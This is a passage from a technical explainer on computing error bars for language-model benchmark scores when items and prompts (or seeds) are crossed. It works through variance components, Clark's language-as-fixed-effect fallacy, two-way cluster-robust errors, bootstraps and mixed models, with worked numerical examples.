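| Training seed | Crossed with items | The claim is about the training method, not one trained model |

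## What happens when the same prompts or seeds are applied to every item?

When an evaluator runs the same five prompts on each of 1,000 questions, every response belongs to one cluster with the four other responses to the same question and to another with the 999 other responses that use the same prompt. Averaging within clusters requires a single list of clusters that keeps all related responses together, and no such list exists here because neither grouping is nested in the other.

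The same pattern arises when an evaluator repeats a whole test with several training seeds, or with several few-shot seeds that each set the examples for every question. The formulas below are written for prompts but also hold for these seeds.

### The variance of a crossed average

Write the score of item i under prompt p as

sᵢₚ = μ + aᵢ + bₚ + (ab)ᵢₚ + eᵢₚ

Here μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the effect of item i (positive for an easy item), and bₚ is the effect of prompt p on all items. The interaction (ab)ᵢₚ is the additional effect of prompt p on item i, and eᵢₚ is the noise in a single response. The items and prompts are random draws from larger populations, and the effects are independent with mean zero. Their variances, called variance components, are σ²a, σ²b, σ²ab and σ²e.

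An experiment with GPT-4 shows both a prompt effect and an interaction. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked the model how many times "mango" appeared in a list, using 500 random lists of each length. Moving the question from before the list to after it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 76.2% on lists of 20 words, and from 89.0% to 96.6% on lists of ten. The move helped at every length they tried, which is the prompt effect, but it helped much more at some lengths than at others, which is the interaction.

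With I items, P prompts and one response per cell, the pooled score averages I item effects, P prompt effects, and IP interactions and noise terms. Its variance is therefore

Var(s̄) = σ²a/I + σ²b/P + (σ²ab + σ²e)/(IP)

Adding items shrinks the first and last terms but does not change σ²b/P. Messing uses a longer version of this formula, with extra terms for temperature and judge models.

The interaction and the noise have the same divisor, and one response per cell isn't enough to separate them. *DEPART* (2026), which analyses seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, leaves the three-way interaction out of its statistical model for this reason. Separating them takes repeated responses in each cell, and each repeat has to be newly generated. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had judge models score the same answers three times, but a caching system at first returned an exact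 copy of an earlier response in 99.8% of the repeated cells, which made the noise appear to be zero.

Now take 1,000 items and five prompts, with σ²a = 0.10, σ²b = 0.002, σ²ab = 0.03 and σ²e = 0.08. The components add up to 0.212, which is the variance of right-or-wrong scores for a model that gets about 70% right. The standard deviation of the prompt effect is √0.002, or about 4.5 points. The variance of the pooled score is

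0.10/1,000 + 0.002/5 + 0.11/5,000 = 0.000100 + 0.000400 + 0.000022 = 0.000522

The true standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.0228, or 2.28 points. Prompts cause less than 1% of the variance of a single score but 77% of the variance of the average, because there are only five prompts.

### What collapsing cancels

Suppose the evaluator collapses to item means, treating each question as a cluster. The mean of item i over the five prompts is

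s̄ᵢ = μ + aᵢ + b̄ + (interaction and noise, averaged over P prompts)

The average prompt effect b̄ is in every item mean. When the evaluator subtracts the pooled score from each item mean, b̄ cancels, so the standard deviation of the item means contains no trace of it. If the five prompts happen to be poor ones that cost the model 3 points on average, all 1,000 item means fall by 3 points and their spread doesn't change. The collapsed variance estimates

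[σ²a + (σ²ab + σ²e)/P]/I

which is the true variance without σ²b/P. In the example, it gives a standard error of 1.10 points, less than half the true one.

Collapsing to prompt means has the opposite fault. All five prompt means contain the average item effect ā, because the model answered the same questions under each prompt. Subtracting the pooled score removes ā, and the collapsed variance estimates

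[σ²b + (σ²ab + σ²e)/I]/P

The standard error omits the term σ²a/I and comes to 2.05 points. This is close to 2.28 only because the omitted term is small with 1,000 items. The evaluator also has to estimate the standard error from five numbers, so 95% of estimates would fall between about 0.7 and 3.4 points.

Some published error bars omit the item effect in the same way, but they are computed across repeated runs instead of prompts. Messing reports that MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, give the standard error across runs of the same tasks. In its system cards, OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem and notes that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Intervals computed in these ways are suitable for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

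The spread of prompt means can also overstate how much prompts matter, because it includes interaction and noise. These contribute about 5% of the variance of a prompt mean with 1,000 items, but would contribute 98% with one item and one response per prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one response per prompt may therefore overestimate the effect of wording.

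### Clustering by cell

A third option is to make each cell its own cluster, because a cell identifies both the item and the prompt. Cameron and Miller say that some economists do the equivalent with states and years, and they call it "very inadequate". The method sets the covariance between two responses to zero if they share only an item or only a prompt.

When each cell has one response, clustering by cell is the same as not clustering, so it gives the naive standard error of √(0.212/5,000), or 0.65 points.

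Collecting several responses per cell doesn't fix the error bars. With ten responses per cell, clustering by cell correctly accounts for the similarity among those ten, but it gives a standard error of 0.53 points when the true one is 2.25. The 45,000 extra responses reduce the true standard error by 0.03 points.

The table compares the methods when there is one response per cell. The last column assumes that the effects are normally distributed, and the interval for prompt means uses the t multiplier for five clusters.

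| Method | Standard error, in points | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True standard error | 2.28 | 95% |
| Naive, or clustered by cell | 0.65 | 42% |
| Collapsed to item means | 1.10 | 66% |
| Collapsed to prompt means | 2.05 | 93% |

### A Moulton factor for two groupings

The Moulton factor extends to crossed groupings. Each response has P − 1 companions with the same item and I − 1 companions with the same prompt. Counting covariances as before gives

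1 + (P − 1)ρᵢ + (I − 1)ρₚ

where ρᵢ = σ²a/σ² is the correlation between two responses to the same item under different prompts, and ρₚ = σ²b/σ² is the correlation between responses to different items under the same prompt. In the example these are 0.47 and 0.0094. The factor is 1 + 1.9 + 9.4, or 12.3, so the 5,000 responses give about as much information as 406 independent ones.

The tiny correlation within prompts adds five times as much to the factor as the large correlation within items, because each response shares its prompt with 999 others and its item with only four. An evaluator who looked only at the two correlations would probably cluster by item and ignore the prompts. Moulton's wage example also combined a weak correlation with very large clusters.

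That example, published in 1990, had only one grouping, by state. Moulton's earlier paper, *Random group effects and the precision of regression estimates*, had crossed groupings. According to Cameron and Miller, it modelled the logarithm of workers' earnings with a random effect for each year of schooling, another for each year of age and a third for each number of weeks worked. A 40-year-old with 12 years of schooling shares one effect with other 40-year-olds and another with other people who had 12 years of schooling. Averaging the workers by schooling would not have produced independent observations, because workers of the same age appear in different schooling groups.

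### More items can't remove the prompt error

As the number of items grows, the true standard error in the example approaches √(0.002/5), or 2.0 points, and goes no lower. The standard error from item means goes to zero:

| Items, with five prompts | True | Prompt means | Item means | Coverage using item means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.02 | 2.49 | 3.49 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2.28 | 2.05 | 1.10 | 66% |
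| 10,000 | 2.03 | 2.01 | 0.35 | 26% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

A bigger benchmark therefore makes the item-collapsed interval less reliable. The problem is hardly noticeable with 100 items, where collapsing to prompt means works worse. With 10,000 items, the item-collapsed interval is extremely narrow and usually does not contain the target value.

Messing found the same pattern using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had judge models vote instead and computed naive intervals from one judge and one prompt. The intervals' coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000.

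Most evaluations use a single prompt, which is the worst case. With 1,000 items and P = 1, the true standard error in the example is 4.70 points, but the usual formula gives 1.45. For the 500 lists of 20 words, the usual interval for GPT-4 is ±4.4 points, but the other wording moved the score by 28 points. Ball and colleagues conclude that the real margin of error is at least as large as one based only on sampling the lists.

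With a fixed budget, using fewer items and more prompts can reduce the standard error. With 5,000 responses, the standard error is 4.52 points for 5,000 items and one prompt, but 2.05 points for 500 items and ten prompts. The best ratio of items to prompts in this model is σ²a/σ²b, which is 50 here.

Judges can impose a similar limit. Anand studied how reliably judge models rank AI systems and found that one error term, the interaction between systems and judges, depends on the number of judges, not the number of items. With one judge scoring answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, reliability could not exceed 0.60 however many questions there were. That estimate came from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models as judges, the limit was 0.80. When the judges compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, the limit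 rose to 0.986, so it can be too high to matter. The limit depends on the size of the shared component, which an evaluator has to measure.

### New prompts for each item

The prompt error persists because the items share their prompts. If the evaluator wrote five new wordings for every question, 5,000 in all, the prompts would be nested in the items. Each prompt effect would then occur only once, and the variance would be

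σ²a/I + (σ²b + σ²ab + σ²e)/(IP)

The standard error would be 1.11 points, and collapsing to item means would estimate it correctly. An evaluator who wants a general claim about a model could therefore halve the error by varying the prompts more, without collecting a single extra response. (Writing 5,000 equivalent wordings is hard, but drawing them at random from a large pool gets most of the benefit.)

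Random word choice usually puts no lower limit on the variance of a benchmark score. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out that both terms in the variance formula for repeated answers shrink as the number of questions grows.

### When item means are right

Collapsing to item means gives the correct standard error, 1.10, when the five prompts are fixed, as they would be for a product that uses exactly these five. The target is then the model's average score with these prompts, μ + b̄. This includes the average prompt effect, b̄, so the standard error should not count it as error.

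The interaction between questions and prompts still counts as error, because new questions would interact with the five prompts differently. The item means already include it. Messing similarly recommends keeping the prompts and judges fixed and resampling only the matches when the interval is about a fixed panel.

The same reasoning gives a standard error for each combination of fixed and random groupings:

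| Items | Prompts | Standard error, in points | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 2.28 | Neither way of collapsing works |
| Random | Fixed | 1.10 | Collapse to item means |
| Fixed | Random | 2.05 | Collapse to prompt means |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0.40 | Repeat the responses in each cell |

The naive standard error of 0.65 is not correct for any of these targets.

Educational researchers call this kind of analysis generalizability theory and have long used it to decide how many questions and graders an exam needs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate language learners' writing. It treats prompts as random and lets the researcher choose whether the rating models are random or fixed. If they are fixed, the average interaction between a learner's response and those models counts as part of the quantity being measured instead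 of as error, as the prompt effect does above.

### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists who study language argued about crossed groupings decades before language models were evaluated. In a typical experiment, every participant reads the same words, so participants and words are crossed. Researchers in the 1960s usually averaged each participant's responses and analysed the participant means. That analysis accounts for differences between people but treats the chosen words as the only words of interest, even though the researchers drew conclusions about language in general.

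Edmund Coleman pointed this out in 1964, and Herbert Clark made the argument famous in 1973 as "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One researcher draws a random set of nouns and a random set of verbs, gives them to many participants, and finds that people do significantly better on the nouns. Another draws different words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Both results would replicate with new participants as long as each researcher kept the same words, because the nouns happened to be easier in one study and the verbs in the other. Testing more participants would therefore make each researcher more confident in a false conclusion.

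In a benchmark, the questions correspond to the participants and the prompts to the words. Testing a thousand questions with five prompts is like testing a thousand people with five words.

### Two tests and min F′

Clark's readers already had two simple analyses. One averages over words and tests the participant means, giving a statistic called F1. The other averages over participants and tests the word means, giving F2. (An F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation expected from error. For two conditions, it is the square of a t-statistic.) Each analysis accounts for one source of error and ignores the other. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that either test could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

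Clark's solution was a statistic called quasi-F, whose error includes both sources. It was laborious to compute, so Clark also gave a lower bound that needs only the two familiar statistics:

min F′ = F1 × F2/(F1 + F2)

Taking reciprocals gives 1/min F′ = 1/F1 + 1/F2, which amounts to adding the two error variances. In the benchmark example, the variances from item means and prompt means add up to 0.000122 + 0.000422 = 0.000544, which gives a standard error of 2.33 points. This is slightly above the true 2.28 because both variances include the interaction and noise, so the sum counts them twice. The overestimate makes the test statistic slightly too small, which is why its name includes "min".

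Forster and Dickinson found that min F′ was usually very close to quasi-F. Both were very conservative when words differed little or when the treatment affected all participants about equally.

For a time, the *Journal of Memory and Language* made min F′ a standard for publication. But many researchers adopted a looser rule and claimed an effect if F1 and F2 were both significant. That rule is too lenient. If F1 and F2 are both 5, each is significant at the 5% level in a large study, but min F′ is only 2.5, which is not significant. The rule in effect uses the larger of the two error variances instead of roughly their sum. With plenty of participants and words, the false positive rate can reach about 17%.

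Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, measured these rates in simulated experiments with no real effect. Each word appeared in only one of two conditions, and every participant saw all the words. They tested at the 5% level:

| Test | 8 participants, 8 words | 20 participants, 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| Participant means (F1) | 31.0% | 23.8% |
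| Word means (F2) | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| F1 and F2 both significant | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Quasi-F | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Crossed mixed model, t test | 8.8% | 5.5% |

Requiring both tests to be significant was hardly better than using word means alone.

### Objections to Clark

In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) argued that psychologists had misunderstood both the problem and Clark's solution. They showed that requiring both tests to be significant still produces too many false positives. They also objected to applying one remedy to every experiment, because the right analysis depends on the design. They later corrected an error in the paper's degrees of freedom for min F′.

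In a counterbalanced experiment, half the participants see each word in one condition and half see it in the other. An easy word then helps both conditions equally, so its effect cancels from the difference between them. For this design, Raaijmakers and colleagues recommended analyzing participant means, which might seem invalid under Clark's argument.

The cancellation is complete only if the treatment works equally well on every word. *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) considers the case in which only some words show the effect. Counterbalancing does not remove this interaction between words and treatment, so a researcher who wants to generalize to new words still has to allow for the chance of having picked unusually responsive ones.

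### Crossed mixed models

Baayen and colleagues proposed replacing these tests with mixed models, which estimate the variance components for participants and words together from the individual responses. They illustrated the problem with averaging by comparing an experiment in which all participants respond to the same words with one in which each participant gets different words. An analysis that first summarises each participant's data is the same in both cases. It is correct for the second experiment, but in the first it misses the error that the shared words cause. Averaging the scores for each benchmark item has the same weakness, because the calculation is the same whether all the questions share five prompts or each question has its own five.

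The mixed model also works well with missing data. When Baayen and colleagues deleted a fifth of the responses at random, its false positive rate was 5.2%, and it detected a real effect 84% of the time, compared with 81% for quasi-F.

Analyzing individual responses instead of averages can change a conclusion as well as its error bar. In one example, 26 participants decided whether strings of letters were words. Seeing the same unfamiliar word 40 trials earlier appeared to slow people down, compared with having seen only its base word. The researchers then removed outliers and adjusted for the speed of the preceding response, the participant's reaction to the earlier word and the frequency of the base word. After these changes, the repetition turned out to speed people up. Averaging over participants or words would have discarded the order of the trials.

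These models were still uncommon in language research in 2008, but *DEPART* now describes them as standard in psycholinguistics and uses one for its panel of language models. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a participant who reads 40 sentences. If the target is an average over sessions, Lin's first choice is to average the responses within each session. When the same items recur in every session, Lin prefers a mixed model with crossed effects for sessions and items.

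## Which methods work when groupings cross?

If items and prompts both count as random, error bars computed from item means leave out the variation between prompts, and error bars computed from prompt means leave out the variation between items. Adding the two variances, as min F′ does, includes both sources but counts the interaction and the noise twice. The methods below subtract the double count, resample both groupings or estimate each variance component separately, though a different design can make all of them unnecessary.

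### Two-way cluster-robust errors

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, gave economists a formula that needs only ordinary software for one-way clustering. (Other researchers reached it independently at about the same time.) For a benchmark average it takes four steps:

1. Compute the cluster-robust variance with items as the clusters, V(items).
2. Compute it again with prompts as the clusters, V(prompts).
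3. Compute it a third time with each combination of item and prompt as its own cluster, V(cells).
4. Take the square root of V(items) + V(prompts) − V(cells).

A cluster-robust variance sums the products of deviations for all pairs of responses in the same cluster, including each response paired with itself. V(items) covers the pairs that share an item, and V(prompts) covers the pairs that share a prompt. Pairs that share both are counted twice, so step 4 removes one copy.

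In the example with 1,000 items and five prompts, the terms have these average values, in millionths:

| Term | Uncorrected | With small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|
| V(items) | 121.9 | 122.0 |
| V(prompts) | 337.6 | 422.0 |
| V(cells) | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Two-way variance | 417.2 | 501.7 |
| Standard error, in points | 2.04 | 2.24 |

The correction multiplies each term by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters for that term. This barely changes the item term when there are 1,000 items, but it raises the prompt term by a quarter because there are only five prompts.

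The corrected standard error is still slightly below the true 2.28, because V(cells) includes a little of the item and prompt effects as well as the interaction and noise. An evaluator with a complete table of scores can instead subtract only the variance left over after removing the item and prompt effects. This gives 122 + 422 − 22 = 522 millionths, which is the true variance.

With only five prompts, the choice of multiplier also affects coverage. If the effects are normally distributed, intervals using the corrected standard error have about 90% coverage with a multiplier of 1.96 and about 97% with 2.78, the t multiplier for five clusters. The t interval is slightly too wide because the five prompts account for only part of the variance, but its coverage is much closer to 95% than the 66% from item means.

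If the items come from templates, the evaluator should replace items with templates in every step of the formula, since Cameron and colleagues advise clustering nested groupings at the highest level. The formula also extends to three crossed groupings, such as items, prompts and judges. The evaluator then computes seven variances, adds the three for single groupings, subtracts the three for pairs of groupings and adds the one for all three together.

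### How much two-way clustering changes in practice

Cameron and colleagues tested the method by extending Bertrand and colleagues' experiment with placebo laws. They used data on 1.36 million working women and invented policies that were correlated both across years within a state and across states within a year. They also added a small artificial shock to wages that was correlated across states. Tests at the 5% level gave these false alarm rates:

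| Clustering | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 91.6% |
| State-year cells | 19.8% |
| States | 16.2% |
| Years | 10.2% |
| States and years | 7.2% |

With 21 years, a multiplier of 1.96 gives a false alarm rate of about 6.4% under the t distribution, so the two-way result is close to what the small number of years alone would produce.

The effect of the second grouping varies widely in real data. One of their examples is a study of trade between 98 countries, with 3,262 country pairs. For the effect of the countries' economic output on trade, the standard error was 0.013 without clustering and averaged 0.031 with clustering by one country in each pair. Two-way clustering raised it to 0.043, 36% above the one-way average before rounding. Cameron and Miller add that two-way clustering still misses some of the correlation in such data, because it does not connect pairs where a country is listed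 first with pairs where the same country is listed second.

Another example is an influential finding that unemployment is lower in US states with a larger share of young workers. Clustering by state raised the standard error from 0.18 to 0.39, and clustering by year as well raised it to 0.61. But in a study of wages and injury risk, clustering by both industry and occupation gave a standard error only about 10% larger than clustering by industry alone. For the effect of risk in a worker's occupation, the two-way standard error was slightly lower than the one clustered by occupation alone.

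### Negative variances

The formula can give a negative variance because it subtracts one estimate from the sum of two others. Suppose there are two items and two prompts, and the first prompt works only on the first item and the second only on the second. Every item mean and every prompt mean is 0.5, so V(items) and V(prompts) are both zero. V(cells) is 0.0625, so the two-way variance is −0.0625.

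*Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (2008 working-paper version) reports that negative variances are infrequent and occur mainly with very few clusters and when there is no real need to cluster in more than one way. It suggests using the largest of the one-way standard errors when this happens. The 2011 article instead describes a matrix correction that replaces negative eigenvalues with zero. That can work for a regression with several coefficients, but a benchmark average has only one variance, so correcting a negative estimate would give a standard error of zero. The 2008 rule is therefore the better choice for a benchmark score.

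A negative result is unlikely for most benchmarks with many items because the items differ in difficulty. In the example, V(items) alone is nearly three times V(cells).

### The need for many levels in both groupings

The theory behind the two-way formula assumes many clusters in both groupings. In practice, the grouping with fewer clusters limits the formula's accuracy, and in most evaluations that grouping is the prompts.

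Cameron and colleagues measured this in simulated regressions with one observation per cell. The table gives the false alarm rates for two coefficients, tested at the 5% level:

| Clusters in each grouping | Multiplier of 1.96 | t multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 18.4% and 16.5% | 14.5% and 12.9% |
| 20 and 20 | 11.9% and 10.9% | 10.3% and 8.8% |
| 10 and 100 | 11.3% and 10.0% | 7.3% and 6.8% |
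| 100 and 100 | 6.4% and 6.9% | 6.0% and 6.4% |

One suggested rule of thumb is that two-way clustering needs about twice as many clusters in each grouping as one-way clustering would. That may be hard to meet for prompts, because few evaluators write 40 of them. An average is easier to handle than a regression coefficient, as the coverage figures for five prompts show. But those figures depend on prompt effects being normally distributed, and that assumption would fail if one of the five prompts produced very low scores.

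### When the average is not normal

With crossed groupings, the sampling distribution of an average can remain non-normal even with thousands of items and thousands of prompts. Menzel (2017), in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions*, gives a simple example in which each score is the product of an item effect and a prompt effect, both with mean zero, plus noise.

Suppose some questions need long answers and others need short ones, and prompts vary in how much detail they request. A prompt that asks for detail helps on the first kind of question and hurts equally on the second. If all questions are equally hard on average and all prompts equally good, two responses to the same question are uncorrelated but not independent. The shared part of the pooled score is then the average question effect times the average prompt effect. Each average is roughly normal, but their product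 falls very close to zero or very far from it more often than a normal variable would.

Menzel proved that no method can reliably estimate the distribution of the average under every pattern of dependence possible in such cases, however large the sample. *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* (2026) divides the possibilities for regression into five cases, including ones with correlation over time or space. Its bootstrap is valid in four of them, and the paper shows that no method based on the data alone can be uniformly valid in the fifth.

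Non-normality seems a minor concern for benchmark scores. *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors* (Chiang and Sasaki, 2023) proves that the average is approximately normal under mild conditions. Chiang and Sasaki see cause for worry only when the data are the sum of a very small number of interactions like Menzel's, which isn't the case for a benchmark whose items differ in overall difficulty. Having only five prompts is a much more common problem.

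### Resampling items and prompts

A bootstrap for crossed data has to preserve both groupings. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a method that resamples the rows and columns of a table separately. With items as rows and prompts as columns, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 items with replacement from the original 1,000.
2. Separately draw five prompts with replacement from the original five.
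3. Look up the original score for every combination of a drawn item and a drawn prompt, and average them.
4. Repeat many times. The standard deviation of the averages is the standard error.

Resampling whole items and whole prompts keeps together the scores that share an item or a prompt. Resampling individual responses would break up both groupings and give roughly the naive standard error of 0.65 points.

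Owen's motivating data set contained 100 million Netflix movie ratings. Averaged over ratings, the customer had rated about 646 movies and the movie had about 56,200 ratings. These counts multiply the customer and movie variance components in the variance of the mean rating, and a bootstrap that resamples individual ratings leaves them out. Most customers had rated few of the movies, so the table was mostly empty. Owen showed that the row-and-column method still works for such tables, and when some rows or columns are more variable than others.

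Resampling rows and columns is not exact, and Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be, even for a complete table. It counts the interaction and noise three times, which usually makes the standard error slightly too large. In the example, this would add 44 millionths to a variance of 522 millionths. But resampling only five prompts also makes the prompt term a fifth too small, and the resulting standard error is about 2.2 points.

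The overcount matters more when neither grouping affects the scores. Menzel shows that the bootstrap variance is then three times the true variance, so the standard error is about 1.7 times its true value. Owen mentions a possible fix, running the naive bootstrap as well and subtracting twice its variance, though the result can be negative.

*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the idea to any number of groupings. The analyst gives each item and each prompt a random weight instead of resampling them, then weights each response by the product of its item's and prompt's weights. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, proved that the row-and-column bootstrap is valid for a wide range of statistics as the numbers of rows and columns grow. They also applied a related bootstrap to international trade, where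 many fewer variables remained significant once they allowed for dependence between pairs of countries that share a member.

Machine-learning researchers adopted the approach for training seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) was released with models from repeated training runs of BERT, an early language model from Google. Every model is tested on the same examples, so seeds and examples are crossed. The paper's Multi-Bootstrap accounts for the seed of the original training, the seed of any later fine-tuning and the limited number of test examples. It estimates how a training procedure performs on average, so it requires several trained models. An evaluator with only one released model has no training seeds to resample, so the method is mainly limited to developers and to researchers who train small models.

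### Estimating the components and projecting the error

A bootstrap gives the error of the evaluation that someone has already run. To find out what ten prompts would have achieved, an evaluator needs the separate variance components. For a complete table with one response per cell, simple arithmetic is enough:

1. From each score, subtract its item mean and its prompt mean, then add the pooled score. Square the results, add them up and divide by (I − 1)(P − 1). This estimates σ²ab + σ²e.
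2. Take the variance of the item means and subtract the result of step 1 divided by P. This estimates σ²a.
3. Take the variance of the prompt means and subtract the result of step 1 divided by I. This estimates σ²b.

On average, the three steps in the example give 0.11, 0.122 − 0.022 = 0.10, and 0.00211 − 0.00011 = 0.002. Crossed mixed models give the same values for complete tables, except when an estimate is negative. They also work when some responses are missing. In the simulated data from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, deleting 3% of the ratings changed no component by more than 0.001.

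Generalizability theory calls this stage a G-study. The second stage, a D-study, puts the estimates into the variance formula with different numbers of items and prompts. Here are three ways to spend another 5,000 responses in the example:

| Design | Responses | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 5 prompts | 5,000 | 2.28 |
| The same, with two responses per cell | 10,000 | 2.27 |
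| 2,000 items, 5 prompts | 10,000 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 items, 10 prompts | 10,000 | 1.76 |

(The second row uses the example's separate values for the interaction and the noise.)

Messing used such projections to divide a budget of model calls on MMLU questions. After a pilot with 30 items, the plan was to add items until all 200 were in use, then add prompts. At larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of using a single prompt throughout. Asking every question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the plan's error.

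For a safety benchmark scored by judge models, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only about five percentage points more.

These projections depend on the component estimates, which are imprecise with few prompts. With five prompts and an estimated standard deviation between prompts of 4.5 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.5 to 13 points. With ten prompts, it runs from about 3.0 to 8.3. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends six to ten carefully checked wordings, which are easier to get than more models or judges.

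### What the mixed model assumes

The mixed model treats items and prompts as independent draws and usually assumes that each kind of effect has constant variance. Cameron and colleagues compared this model with the two-way formula in simulations. When the model's assumptions were true, it did very well even with ten clusters in each grouping, where the two-way formula with a t multiplier still had a false-alarm rate of 12.6% for one coefficient. When the size of the noise depended on the explanatory variables, the model's false-alarm rate was about 9% even with 100 clusters in each grouping, compared with 6% to 7% for the two-way formula.

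A benchmark average has no explanatory variables apart from the constant, so this weakness matters less. In a complete table, the variance estimate stays right on average even if some items are noisier than others. Messing also simulated several violations of the model's assumptions, and the bias never exceeded 9%.

A linear model fits right-or-wrong scores imperfectly. A prompt can't add five points to an item the model already answers correctly every time, so some of the prompt effect appears as an interaction between prompt and item. This does little harm when the average score is well away from 0% and 100%, because the variance formula needs only variances and covariances.

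Logistic and probit mixed models avoid impossible predictions by putting the effects on another scale, but the evaluator then has to convert the result back into a score. If a probit model puts the typical item at 1 and the standard deviation of item difficulty is also 1, the typical item has an 84% success rate, but the average over all items is only 76%. Reporting the typical item's rate as the benchmark score would overstate the score by eight points. Messing refitted the MMLU data with a logistic model and again found that items were by far the largest source of variance, although the prompt terms' share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

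### When the prompt variance comes out as zero

Step 3 above can give a negative number. This happens when the prompt means differ by less than we would expect from the interaction and noise alone. Most mixed-model programs don't allow negative variances, so they report zero, often with a warning about a "singular" fit.

Small studies often give a prompt variance estimate of zero. If the benchmark in the example had only 100 items, this would happen about 16% of the time with five prompts and about 30% of the time with three, even though the true prompt effect has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The prompt term then drops out of the variance, and the error bar shrinks to the one from item means.

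An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that prompts don't matter. With 100 items and five prompts, if the prompt means vary exactly as much as noise alone would produce, the estimate is zero, but the 95% interval for the standard deviation between prompts still extends to about 9 points. An evaluator can use that upper limit to calculate a worst-case error bar. The evaluator can instead fit a Bayesian model, whose prior keeps the prompt variance above zero, but with so few prompts the result will depend heavily on the prior. If neither is acceptable, the evaluator can treat the prompts as fixed and make a claim about those prompts only.

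### One new prompt for each item

The simplest solution is to stop sharing prompts. New wordings for every item leave the prompts nested in the items, as in the earlier design with five new wordings per question. With just one new prompt and one response per item, the variance of the score is

(σ²a + σ²b + σ²ab + σ²e)/I

In the example, the variance is 0.212/1,000, so the standard error is 1.46 points. Five thousand responses with five shared prompts gave a standard error of 2.28 points, so the new design reduces it by about a third with a fifth of the calls. The naive formula is also correct for the new design, because each item has one response and its own prompt.

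The benefit depends on having many different prompts. If the evaluator assigns each item one prompt from a small pool, the items that receive the same prompt still form a cluster. With K prompts used equally often, the prompt term is σ²b/K:

| Prompts in the pool | Items per prompt | True standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.70 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.47 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.52 |
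| 1,000 | 1 | 1.46 |

The naive formula gives about 1.46 points in every row. A pool of 100 prompts is nearly as good as a new prompt for every item. A pool of five is hardly better than running all five prompts on every item, though it takes 1,000 calls instead of 5,000. With a reused pool, each item has only one prompt, so the evaluator can use one-way clustering by prompt, with the usual caution about few clusters.

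The wordings also have to be independent. If one person writes all 1,000, or a language model produces them by paraphrasing a single original, they may share features that affect every item. The standard error then describes only prompts from that source, not all the prompts that other evaluators might have used.

Because this design uses each prompt with only one item, a low score could be due to either the prompt or the item, and the evaluator can't estimate how sensitive the model is to wording. The evaluator could measure that sensitivity in a small crossed pilot and still use separate prompts in the main evaluation.

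### Software

The cluster bootstrap in *evalci*, the library for comparing language models, handles only one grouping at a time. The library's standard results table has columns for item, model, score, benchmark subset and repeat number, but none for prompt. An evaluator who ran the bootstrap on the five-prompt example with items as clusters would get the error bar from item means, about 1.10 points.

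The Multi-Bootstrap comes with a Python library that handles crossed seeds and test examples. For two-way cluster-robust errors, Stata has the add-on commands ivreg2 and cgmreg, and R has the package multiwayvcov. The R package lme4 fits crossed mixed models, with a formula such as `score ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|prompt)` for one response per cell. All of these need a table with one row per response and a column for each grouping. An evaluator who runs each prompt as a separate job has to merge the item-level results, not the average scores, and add a prompt column.

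| Method | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsing to item means | Fixed prompts, or new prompts for every item | Misses the error from shared random prompts |
| Two-way cluster-robust error | Many items and many prompts | Too small with few prompts; occasionally negative |
| Row-and-column bootstrap | Many items and many prompts | Too large when neither grouping matters; the prompt term is too small with few prompts |
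| Crossed mixed model | Independent effects and enough prompts to estimate their variance | May report a prompt variance of zero; imprecise with few prompts |
| Projection to other designs | Good estimates of the components | Repeats any error in those estimates |
| One new prompt per item | Many independent, equivalent wordings | Can't measure sensitivity to prompts; loses its advantage with a small reused pool |

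## Does comparing two models on the same items remove the problem?

Comparing two models on the same items removes part of the problem. Most people use benchmark scores to see whether one model is better than another, and the models have usually answered the same questions. An evaluator can then subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and analyse the differences, as in the earlier comparison of French and Thai scores. This cancels anything that affects both models equally, but not anything that favours one model. If many items share something that favours one model, their differences are correlated and the Moulton problem remains.

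### What pairing gains

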